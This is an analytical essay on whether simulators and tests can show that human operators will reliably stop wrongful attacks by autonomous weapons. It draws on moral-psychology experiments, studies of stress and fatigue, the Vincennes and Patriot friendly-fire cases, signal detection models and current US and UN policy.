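In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken or stop a painful shock to someone they had just met. They could keep whatever they didn't spend, and a random multiplier could turn it into as much as £200. After each choice, they watched the other person's hand react on video. Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

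People who believed the shocks were real kept £12.52 on average, compared with £1.53 for those who only imagined them. All 20 people in the real version kept some money, while only 7% of the readers said they would keep any. The researchers also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74% wrongly thought participants would keep less money if the shocks were real.

The video was a recording, so the "real" version was itself a simulation that people believed. But belief in the shocks can't explain the whole difference, because the money was real too. When people believed both were real, the money seems to have influenced them more than the other person's pain. Military simulators could mislead in the same way if they show the victim but leave out what pushes an operator to attack, such as friendly troops asking for help or an impatient commander. Trainees would then look more careful than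 they would be in war.

A further experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues is more encouraging for simulators. Fifteen people went through the same procedure, including meeting the other person and feeling a sample shock, but they knew the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They saw a blank blue screen instead of the video. They kept about as much imaginary money as the first group had kept in real money. The groups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of about £3 in either direction. Even so, a detailed setting seems to have brought people's choices much closer to those of people who believed the harm was real.

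People can make the same choice in an imaginary situation as in a real one and still feel differently about it. Someone who keeps £12 of imaginary money has nothing to regret the next day. A good simulator might therefore predict operators' choices fairly well but reveal very little about how they would feel afterwards.

Other experiments use versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can redirect a threat from a larger group to a smaller one. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed students two cages connected to a shock machine. After 20 seconds, a very painful shock would go to the cage with five mice unless the student pressed a button to send it to the cage with one. Of the 192 students who faced this choice in the laboratory, 16% did not press the button. Among 83 students who only read about the choice, 34% said they would not press it. No mouse received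 a shock.

*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, an earlier study of moral choices, offers one explanation for such differences. Being in a situation can put people in a "hot" emotional state, and people who calmly imagine the situation are bad at predicting how that state would affect them.

The students had also answered ten imaginary moral dilemmas beforehand. Their answers didn't clearly predict what they did with the mice, but did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt about it. Bostyn et al. conclude that imaginary dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. Colman (2019), in a critique, thought they probably have some. The published figures are compatible with his view. Each one-point rise in a student's preference for reducing total harm went with 35% higher odds of redirecting the shock from the mice, but that estimate is uncertain,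 ranging from roughly a 34% fall to a 174% rise. The corresponding rise for the imaginary mice, 114%, is well within that range.

A later and larger experiment with human victims also supports Colman. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an early account of the experiment, reports that 438 participants had to choose between letting two people receive a painful shock and giving it to a third person instead. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a newer version of the paper, reports that answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. People's answers in an exercise therefore help predict what they will do, but not reliably enough to depend on for any one person.

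These shocks were real but safe, and the people who received them had agreed to take part. In the mouse paper, Bostyn's team argued that such consent would distort the dilemma, which is about harm to innocent people who never agreed to it. The experiment differs from war in the same way, because a person killed in a mistaken strike hasn't volunteered.

### What remains when people know that nothing is real

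Twelve people in the mouse study said they had been completely certain no shock would come, yet only four of them said they hadn't felt uncomfortable. They answered during the debriefing, as they were learning the truth, so they may have overstated their certainty. The virtual version of Milgram's experiment is a better test because nobody in it was deceived.

Slater and colleagues asked 34 people to give "electric shocks" to a woman they knew was computer-generated. Twenty-three of them could see and hear her throughout as she complained, demanded to stop, and finally slumped forward in her chair. The other 11 saw her only during a brief introduction, after which she answered by text and did not protest.

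| | Saw and heard her (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 | 0 |
| Stopped or had wanted to stop | 12 | 1 |
| Average heart rate at rest | 70 beats a minute | 78 |
| Average heart rate near the end | 78 beats a minute | 79 |
| Typical wait when she first fell silent near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

An upsetting film might also raise people's heart rates, so the waiting times are more informative. Under the rules, silence counted as a wrong answer and meant another shock. Participants who could see her gave her extra time, and eight of them read the question out again, which people wouldn't usually do for a character in a film.

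However, some participants said they could continue only by repeatedly reminding themselves that nothing was really happening. Knowing this made their discomfort bearable but didn't remove it. The researchers describe the reactions as similar to those in Milgram's experiments but less intense. The virtual woman's milder protests may explain part of that difference. The design also can't separate the effects of her face, voice and objections, because the text group had none of them.

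Pretend violence can also produce a bodily reaction. In a 2012 experiment by Cushman, Gray and colleagues, reported in *Simulating Murder*, participants performed acts such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face, knowing the acts were harmless. The blood vessels in their extremities narrowed more than when they watched similar acts or did something nonviolent that took as much physical effort. The researchers interpret this narrowing as a sign of aversion.

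*Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) distinguishes two things people can dislike: an outcome, such as another person's pain, and performing the action that normally causes it. This helps to explain the result. Someone who fires a fake gun at a person's face avoids the bad outcome but still performs the action, so some of the aversion remains.

This surviving aversion is probably weaker in drone crews. Squeezing a trigger on a control stick looks and feels nothing like stabbing or shooting someone at close range, and the people on the screen don't speak to the crew or look them in the eye. Crews' distress after a strike is more likely to come from its outcome, and a simulated strike harms no one. The problem is even greater for supervisors of autonomous weapons, who may see only a symbol or a name and may do nothing while the weapon attacks. Their task offers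 hardly any of the cues that troubled people in these experiments. In a real attack, most of its moral weight would have to come from knowing that the symbol stands for a person.

A simulator can still cause genuine shame if it shows people something about themselves. A trainee who kills a simulated child through carelessness may reasonably think that he would have killed a real one. Some of Slater's participants described a similar feeling of "what if it were real?". This shame concerns what the trainee might do, which he still has a chance to change, whereas someone who has killed a child can't change what he did.

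### What happens after the session

Even a trainee who briefly believed a simulated strike was real would not experience most of what follows an actual strike. In the accounts from Reaper crews, the worst part is often what they see or learn afterwards.

| After a real strike | What a simulator could include | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The crew watches the scene | Footage of bodies and grieving relatives | Knowing that these people are grieving because of what the crew did |
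| The crew learns that the victim was a civilian | The same news, days after the exercise | An act that nobody can take back |
| Investigators examine the strike | An inquiry that could affect the trainee's career | A victim's family, and possible legal charges |
| The crew carries out more strikes over the years | Many sessions | A growing number of real deaths |
| The operator goes home | The trainee goes home too | Something he can't forget or may not be allowed to discuss |

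Learning the truth late can be especially hard to simulate. For nearly three weeks, the US military defended the Kabul strike that killed Zemari Ahmadi, before admitting that it had killed only civilians. Anyone involved could have spent that time believing they had prevented a bombing, and then had to reinterpret everything they had seen. A trainer could send a trainee similar news about an exercise, which might usefully teach them how confident people can be when they are wrong. But the trainee would probably feel embarrassed rather than guilty.

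The experiment with human victims shows that even a few minutes of aftermath can affect people. Participants watched the volunteers receive the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. One said they had deliberately done the opposite of the first time. Bostyn writes that the team could not predict someone's second choice from the first. A test that measures one decision per person would miss such changes.

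A person's longer history may matter more. Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real Life Social Contexts*, describe people who said that their past experiences of obeying orders had made them unwilling to cause further harm. They conclude that no single experimental setting can capture the full complexity of human behaviour. An operator's response to his hundredth strike might likewise depend on what happened after the first 99, which could have made him more reluctant, more confident or numb. Practising 99 strikes in a simulator would not give him that history.

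### Preparing people without injuring them

Armed forces can reply that training doesn't have to injure people to prepare them. Pilots learn to handle an engine failure without crashing, and it would be absurd to make a trainee feel like a killer just to show him that killing is serious.

This is a good reply where decisions are concerned. Trainees can practise noticing when the evidence for a target is weak, asking for more time, stopping an attack already under way, and telling a commander that they won't take a shot. None of this requires them to believe that somebody has died. After an exercise, an instructor can ask what they assumed about the person on the screen and what would have changed their mind. The Cambridge experiments suggest that such practice will be more realistic if trainees work through the decision step by step, in a detailed setting with the usual pressures, than if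 they discuss it in a classroom.

Practice could also correct operators' ideas about themselves. Most people in the Cambridge survey were wrong about how real stakes would affect others, and operators may be just as wrong about themselves. An operator who is sure he would never approve a doubtful target may learn otherwise when he approves one after an instructor has hurried him for an hour.

The reply is less convincing about preparing people for having killed. Some of the crew members Campo interviewed thought that nothing could have prepared them for their first strike. A simulator can show a trainee what the aftermath looks like, so that the images don't come as a surprise, but he can't learn from it whether he will be able to live with having killed someone. Talking honestly with people who have killed might help more, and so might knowing that he can refuse a strike or ask for help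 without losing his career.

Trainees might also learn the wrong moral lesson from simulators. If every exercise ends when the target disappears, they may get used to thinking of the explosion as the end of the matter. If they repeatedly fire on simulated people, they may lose some of the aversion that Cushman's team measured, and with it a reason to hesitate. The experiments described here tested neither possibility, because each participant took part only briefly. Trainers could at least continue some exercises long enough to show who was hurt.

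Using a simulator to judge people is riskier than using it to teach them. *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress* (Berkun, 1964) reports later results from the staged emergencies, in which experienced soldiers did better than trainees when they thought the danger was real but worse on a comparable task without a threat. The experienced soldiers may have seen little reason to try hard when nothing was at stake. An armed force that chose its operators by their scores in a low-stakes simulator could therefore reject some of the people who would do best in a real emergency.

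## How stress and fatigue affect the decision to approve or stop a strike

Berkun's experienced soldiers performed better when they thought the danger was real, so the stress missing from a simulator doesn't always make people perform worse. Its effect probably depends on the task. Adrenaline might help an operator who has watched an empty road since midnight, but it is less likely to help one who has a minute to work out whether a radar track is an enemy missile or a friendly jet.

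### What changes in the operator's judgement

Under stress, people tend to concentrate on whatever seems most important and notice less of everything else. This helps if they concentrate on the right thing. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, reports that officers who looked quickly at the right place made more accurate decisions. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect went from looking at the object in his hand 18% of the time to 71%. But narrowed attention makes it easier for a drone operator to miss the sign of a mistake, which may be a child at the edge of the picture or a number on another monitor.

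Acute stress tends to reduce working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. An operator may need to remember where a vehicle was two minutes ago, which building is a clinic and when a friendly patrol is due. Worry takes up some of this limited capacity. Well-practised routines need much less working memory, so a stressed crew can follow the launch procedure without error and still have the wrong target.

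Time pressure can make people settle on an interpretation too early. *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making* (Harman, Zhang and Greening, 2019) reviews research that models the decision to shoot as a gradual build-up of evidence. In these models, a person acts once the evidence passes a threshold. Hurry lowers the threshold, and someone who already expects an attack starts closer to it. After deciding, people may also interpret new information to fit what they already believe.

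Some police officers have to act on incomplete evidence because waiting for proof could kill them. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of police cadets, describes an experiment in which suspects took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise a gun and fire, while officers already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to shoot back. But the same paper cites research on Norwegian officers, who tended to hold their fire in real confrontations until an attack had begun. A Reaper crew in Nevada can often wait for more evidence, but an air-defence crew that thinks a missile is coming may not be able to.

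Fatigue causes brief lapses in which a person fails to respond at all. *Cognitive performance, fatigue, emotional and physiological strains in simulated long-duration flight missions* (Rosa, Lyskov and colleagues, 2022) studied 12 people during a simulated 11-hour mission in a Gripen fighter. Performance on a simple task fell after about seven hours, and the decline was related to how tired participants said they felt. Their heart rate variability did not change over time, so a heart monitor would not have revealed this decline. Variability was higher in people who felt more bored and passive, which a researcher could easily mistake for healthy relaxation.

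Lapses in attention are especially dangerous with a weapon that fires unless someone intervenes, because an operator can score well on average over a shift and still miss the ten seconds in which she could have stopped an attack.

### Trusting the machine when more is at stake

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, distinguishes reliance, in which an operator doesn't interfere with the machine, from compliance, in which she actively accepts its recommendation. Time pressure can increase both, because checking takes time. But if the machine's output is hard to read, a hurried operator may trust a colleague's word instead.

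Higher stakes might make people check an automated system more. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used a self-driving car in a simulator and were free to watch videos during the drives. The first drive was in sunshine. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves, and participants believed that half of their payment depended on how well they drove. They trusted the car less on the second drive, watched the road more and took over the steering more often.

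If operators respond to real stakes in the same way, low-stakes simulators could exaggerate automation bias. But the swerves gave drivers a good reason to distrust the car whatever the stakes, and everyone did the low-risk drive first. The drivers were also protecting their own pay and, in the simulated scenario, their own lives, rather than the life of a stranger.

Ebinger and colleagues cite an earlier decision-making task in which people relied less on automated suggestions when mistakes had worse consequences, but also a study in which greater risk did not reduce reliance on navigation advice. In the third drive of their own study, the car swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Trust dropped at once but later recovered fully, and drivers went back to watching less as soon as the swerving stopped. Whether the failure came early or late in the drive made no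 difference to trust. An operator who catches one wrong target might likewise soon trust the software as much as before.

### Where moderate stress helps

Psychologists often describe stress and performance as following an upside-down U, with people performing best under moderate stress. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is hard to test because a researcher can explain almost any result by deciding afterwards where the top of the curve was.

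Still, results from Berkun's experienced soldiers and from survival training suggest that some stress can help. Moderate stress probably helps most when the main danger is boredom or lack of effort, or when the person has practised the right response many times.

There is less reason to expect stress to help an operator realise that her first interpretation was wrong. In the Canadian police shooting scenario, officers who showed signs of more sympathetic nervous system activity performed somewhat worse. None of these experiments varied stress in small steps while people checked a machine's targets, so nobody knows what level of stress would be best for that job.

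### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military aircraft used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser hit the airliner with two missiles, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded what its consoles displayed, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), could compare the data with what the crew remembered seeing.

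The crew made their first mistake when they tried to identify the aircraft by its transponder, which answers a radio challenge with a code. A crew member selected the airliner on his console, but the equipment kept receiving signals from near the airfield because he had to adjust its range by hand and didn't do so for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up the code of a military plane on the ground, which matched one that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and he announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

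The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the July 4 holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The aircraft was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings. Meanwhile, one of the cruiser's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that equipment fell over in the control room.

The tactical information coordinator, who was passing on radar information, then reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, but the recordings show that it was climbing the whole time. The captain's main air-defence adviser repeated the reports without looking at his console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the people who made the reports. Captain Will Rogers fired about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the aircraft.

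Drawing on advice from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. Once the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have misread or rejected information that didn't fit, which the specialists called "scenario fulfillment."

This is a plausible example of settling on an interpretation too early, but nobody had measured the crew's stress, and the specialists arrived after the hearings had ended. Fogarty also gave a simpler explanation, that the coordinator might have confused altitude with range on his display, or called out falling range figures that others took for altitude. Stress makes such slips more likely, but people also make them when they are calm.

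The ship's design and organisation made the error harder to catch. The large screens the captain used could not show live altitude. The officer responsible for air defence was inexperienced, so the coordinator led more than his job called for. The captain's adviser also had to talk on the radio, which left him less time to check the track himself.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft that was flying towards them and ignoring their warnings as possibly hostile.

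Rogers had also held his fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, although his adviser wanted to shoot at it, so stress had not simply made him eager to fire. The recordings are strong evidence that the crew misread accurate information, but only moderate evidence that stress caused the misreading. If Crowe was right, a calm crew under the same rules might have fired too.

### The Patriot shootdowns

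The Vincennes crew trusted each other's mistaken reports over correct data from the ship's combat system. American crews operating the Patriot missile-defence system in Iraq in 2003 made the opposite error and relied on the system's incorrect output.

At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributory factors:

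- The computer used very broad criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, based on models from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq.
- The rules of engagement did not adequately protect friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had not loaded one set of identification codes.
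- The Tornado's own transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about.

Neither stress nor fatigue is on the list of faults. The crew may well have felt both, since it was the middle of the night and they thought a missile was coming straight at them. But the listed faults are enough to explain the decision, and a calm, rested crew with the same training would probably have fired as well. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators concluded the crew had acted within the rules and in what they saw as self-defence.

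Some of the time pressure came from the way the Army had taught crews to fight. British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so firing early was not foolish, but it took away a chance to discover the mistake.

On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American F/A-18 pilot. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary contained no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, so it is impossible to tell whether the cause was stress, poor training or something else.

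Hawley (2007), in the Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, attributes the Patriot shootdowns partly to automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but crew training did not include this information. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and train them through repetitive drills. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft.

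Real targets were rare, which made the crews' job harder. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. Patriot hit two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, but Hawley points out that these were two of only 11 American Patriot engagements. So a system that almost never misclassifies a friendly plane can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires.

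The board recommended giving operators more control. The Vincennes crew's failure to read their own displays suggests that this would help only if operators also had the time and information to use that control.

Stress also combined with other failures on December 22, 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier strike group in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Houthi forces had attacked the group with drones and missiles earlier than expected, which added to the strain on crews. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the captain had a poor understanding of the situation and that his team could not help him regain an accurate one. The US Navy blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and crew members' failure to challenge mistakes forcefully. Ubiratã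 Online reports that investigators thought fatigue might have played a role, but the Navy's short summary doesn't mention it.

### Calculating how many mistakes an operator stops

Accident inquiries are a poor guide to how often operators fail, because they rarely consider the mistakes that crews caught. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure both caught and missed mistakes. It divides an operator's decisions into four types: stopping a wrong recommendation, letting a wrong one through, stopping a correct one, and letting a correct one through. The review of police eye-tracking studies sorts decisions to shoot or hold fire in a similar way.

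The theory uses these results to separate the operator's sensitivity from her bias. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well she can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. Bias, written c, is how much evidence she needs before she intervenes. A bias of zero is neutral, and a positive bias means she is reluctant to stop an attack.

In the simplest version, each recommendation gives her some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. These impressions vary, but on average they are stronger for wrong recommendations. If both kinds follow normal distributions with the same spread, then:

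share of wrong recommendations stopped = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of correct recommendations stopped = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

In an invented example, a rested operator has a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral bias, so she stops Φ(1), or 84%, of wrong recommendations, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. Late in a stressful shift, her sensitivity falls to 1.2 and she has a bias of 0.5 against intervening, so she stops Φ(0.6 − 0.5) = Φ(0.1), or 54%.

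| Invented operator | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) | Wrong recommendations stopped, out of 100 | Correct recommendations stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 2 | 0 | 84 | 16 |
| Less sensitive | 1.2 | 0 | 73 | 27 |
| More reluctant to intervene | 2 | 0.5 | 69 | 7 |
| Less sensitive and more reluctant | 1.2 | 0.5 | 54 | 14 |
| Less sensitive but readier to intervene | 1.2 | −0.5 | 86 | 46 |

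During the shift, the number of good strikes the operator cancels falls from 16 to 14 out of 100, but the number of wrong recommendations she lets through rises from 16 to 46. A commander who counts only the cancelled good strikes would think the operator had improved slightly.

In the last row, stress makes the operator more willing to intervene, as higher risk did for Ebinger's drivers. She stops about as many wrong recommendations as she did when rested, but she also stops nearly half of the correct ones. A low-stakes simulator could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many wrongful attacks an operator would stop, depending on whether real stakes make her more or less willing to intervene.

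Rest, more time and a clearer display could improve sensitivity, but bias may depend more on what happens to people who stop an attack. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The rested operator stops 84 of those, but also about 143 of the 900 correct ones, so most of her interventions are mistakes. If her commanders criticise her for each mistake, she may well become more reluctant to intervene.

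Lapses need a separate adjustment because an operator who isn't paying attention doesn't judge the recommendation at all. If lapses make the rested operator miss one recommendation in ten, and the weapon attacks unless she stops it, she stops 76 out of 100 wrong recommendations instead of 84. Researchers haven't yet measured any of these numbers in people supervising autonomous weapons.

### Moral distress

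An operator can see that a recommendation is correct and still not want anyone to die. Moral distress might therefore affect her decisions even when she is rested and has enough time. It could make her hesitate, refuse to take part, become numb or take more care. No published experiment appears to have measured moral distress in operators and then tested how accurately they approve or stop strikes, so the evidence for these effects is indirect.

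Some of the evidence that distress makes people hesitate comes from the virtual version of Milgram's experiment. When the woman fell silent, participants who could see and hear her waited longer before continuing. Their discomfort was much milder than distress about a real killing, but it seems to have delayed them. Such a delay might save someone if the weapon needs approval to attack, but probably not if it attacks unless someone stops it.

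The best evidence from real operations is for refusal. Campo and Lee both interviewed drone crew members who had opted out of strikes or could no longer kill. These interviews show that some people refuse, but not that moral distress makes people better at recognising a wrongful attack. Someone who refuses every strike stops the correct ones as well as the wrong ones, which signal detection theory would treat as an extreme bias towards refusing rather than high sensitivity.

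Evidence of numbing includes the testimony of Yehor, the former Ukrainian drone commander who came to feel nothing when he killed. A numb operator might approve doubtful targets because the people on the screen no longer matter to him, but he might also stay calm enough to read his displays accurately. Researchers would have to compare the mistakes of numb and distressed operators to find out which effect is stronger.

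The most hopeful possibility is that operators become more careful. Some people in Vives and Caspar's research became unwilling to cause further harm, and an operator who once helped to kill a civilian might similarly ask for another camera angle before approving the next strike. This would improve her sensitivity if the extra information helped her tell wrong targets from correct ones. But if she only became more reluctant to approve any strike, she would stop more wrongful attacks without being any better at recognising them.

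## How to test human oversight of lethal weapons

An armed force that relies on operators to stop wrongful attacks needs to know whether stress and fatigue make them more careful or just more reluctant to attack. American policy, states' legal reviews of new weapons and the UN talks on autonomous weapons all deal with human control in some form, but none explicitly requires testing an operator's stress, fatigue or moral state.

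### What the rules require now

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, also requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and to make the controls easy for trained operators to understand.

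These rules mostly concern what the weapon's design lets operators do. A weapon with a clear screen and a working stop button could satisfy them even if a crew on its fourth night shift rarely pressed the button in time. A demanding tester could take "realistic" to include exhausted crews, but the directive doesn't say so. The Pentagon's general rules on fitting equipment to its users cover workload and staffing, so some weapons programmes probably study fatigue anyway.

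Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles are exempt from this review, although their crews often have the least time to think. These weapons must still be tested.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline fell on September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November. The memorandum calls for testing and validation of AI systems but does not mention the condition of the people who use them. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. An operator who is falling asleep can do neither, so fatigue arguably reduces controllability under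 this definition.

US senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rushed update could shorten testing and limit operators' judgement. In his letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked six questions, including ones about friendly fire, enemy manipulation and harm to civilians, but none about operators' fatigue or stress.

The operator's job may also be changing. US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if software starts the attack, lapses in the operator's attention become more dangerous.

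A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but conducts legal reviews of weapons under its own policy. Reviewers typically consider whether forces can direct the weapon at lawful targets and whether it causes needless suffering. If a weapon is lawful only because an operator will stop its mistakes, reviewers should also ask for evidence that operators can do this on an ordinary night shift.

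Such evidence takes time to gather. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, reports that a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons says legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information. Reviewers could read an existing study of tired operators in that time, but they could not carry out a new one. A fast review is easier to justify for weapons that shoot down drones than for weapons that target people, though a counter-drone system can also hit the wrong aircraft.

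The memorandum also tells the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A smaller crew should count as such a change. Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in 2017, the year before its fatal crash in Arizona. Devitt (2022) points out that this left the remaining person with more to do and nobody to help them stay alert.

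International rules will take longer. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, ended a five-day review conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Governments that want the instrument to require human control could use the next two years to agree on what would count as evidence of that control.

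### What a simulator result can support

A failed simulator test is usually more informative than a passed one. If rested operators can't find the stop control in time when nobody is in danger, an armed force has no reason to trust them to find it during a real attack. Some failures have little to do with the operator's state of mind. Uber's self-driving car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit a pedestrian, according to Devitt. Even a crude desktop exercise could have shown that this was too late.

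Suppose a weapon fires ten seconds after selecting a target unless its supervisor stops it. In a calm test, she takes two seconds to notice the target, five to compare two camera views, two to decide and one to press the stop button. The radio link adds another second, for a total of 11, so she would be too late even when calm. An operator who averages eight seconds may also be too slow at times. If she takes more than ten seconds in 15% of trials, she will fail to stop about 15% of wrongful attacks, even if she judges every one correctly.

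A failed test can still mislead, because operators may not try very hard when nothing depends on the result. Testers could offer a bonus for accuracy and see whether the mistakes disappear. If they do, motivation was probably the problem; otherwise, the testers should look at the display, the training and the time available. Either way, the original test provides no evidence that the operators can do the job.

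Simulators are also useful for comparing designs. If operators catch more mistakes with one display than another, that display may well keep its advantage in war, even if everyone performs worse there. But a detailed display that helps a relaxed operator could overwhelm a tired one with three people talking to her on the radio, so the comparison should include busy conditions.

A simulator can also change the speed of events. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests slowing down fast weapons so that people can examine each decision, and speeding up slow ones, such as underwater surveillance vehicles, so that they can see patterns in the system's behaviour. This should help operators understand the system, but it gives little evidence of whether they could stop an attack at its real speed.

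A pass shows only how people performed under the test's conditions. People in a one-hour session will probably expect a wrongful target, whereas a real supervisor might wait weeks for one. Devitt notes that researchers first observed wandering attention in British naval radar operators, who missed more signals as their watches went on. An accurate machine may make this worse by giving its supervisor fewer errors to find.

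### The rule of three

Even for the conditions in the test, a perfect score leaves some doubt. Suppose operators face 300 wrongful attacks in a simulator and stop every one. If their true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

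p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 trials, it gives an upper limit of 1%. The exact limits for other numbers of trials are similar to what the rule predicts:

| Wrongful attacks in the test, all stopped | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether a 1% failure rate among operators is good enough depends partly on how often the weapon is wrong. If it proposes 20,000 attacks and one in 20 is wrongful, operators will have to stop 1,000 attacks. If they miss 1% of those, about ten will go ahead, and each could kill several people.

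Only wrong recommendations to attack count as trials. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the testers need 6,000 recommendations to get 300 trials. At one a minute, that is 100 hours of testing. They could make half of the recommendations wrong and finish in ten hours, but operators would soon expect mistakes and look harder for them. An operator could also get a perfect score by stopping every attack, so the testers have to count the correct attacks she cancels too.

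The trials are unlikely to be fully independent either. If ten operators each face 30 wrongful attacks, someone who misunderstands the display may make the same mistake repeatedly. In the extreme case, each person either always succeeds or always fails, so the test amounts to only ten trials. Even if all ten people succeed, up to about 26% of operators could be unable to do the job. Testing 300 people once each would avoid this problem, but few armed forces have 300 trained operators to spare.

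Repeating a test until someone passes makes the result even less reliable. If the true failure rate is 1%, a developer who runs the 300-trial test ten times has about a 40% chance of at least one perfect score. Reviewers therefore need the results of every attempt. They also need to know when each test took place, because operators who succeed in all 300 trials at 10 a.m. could still fail often at 4 a.m.

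### Testing tired and stressed crews

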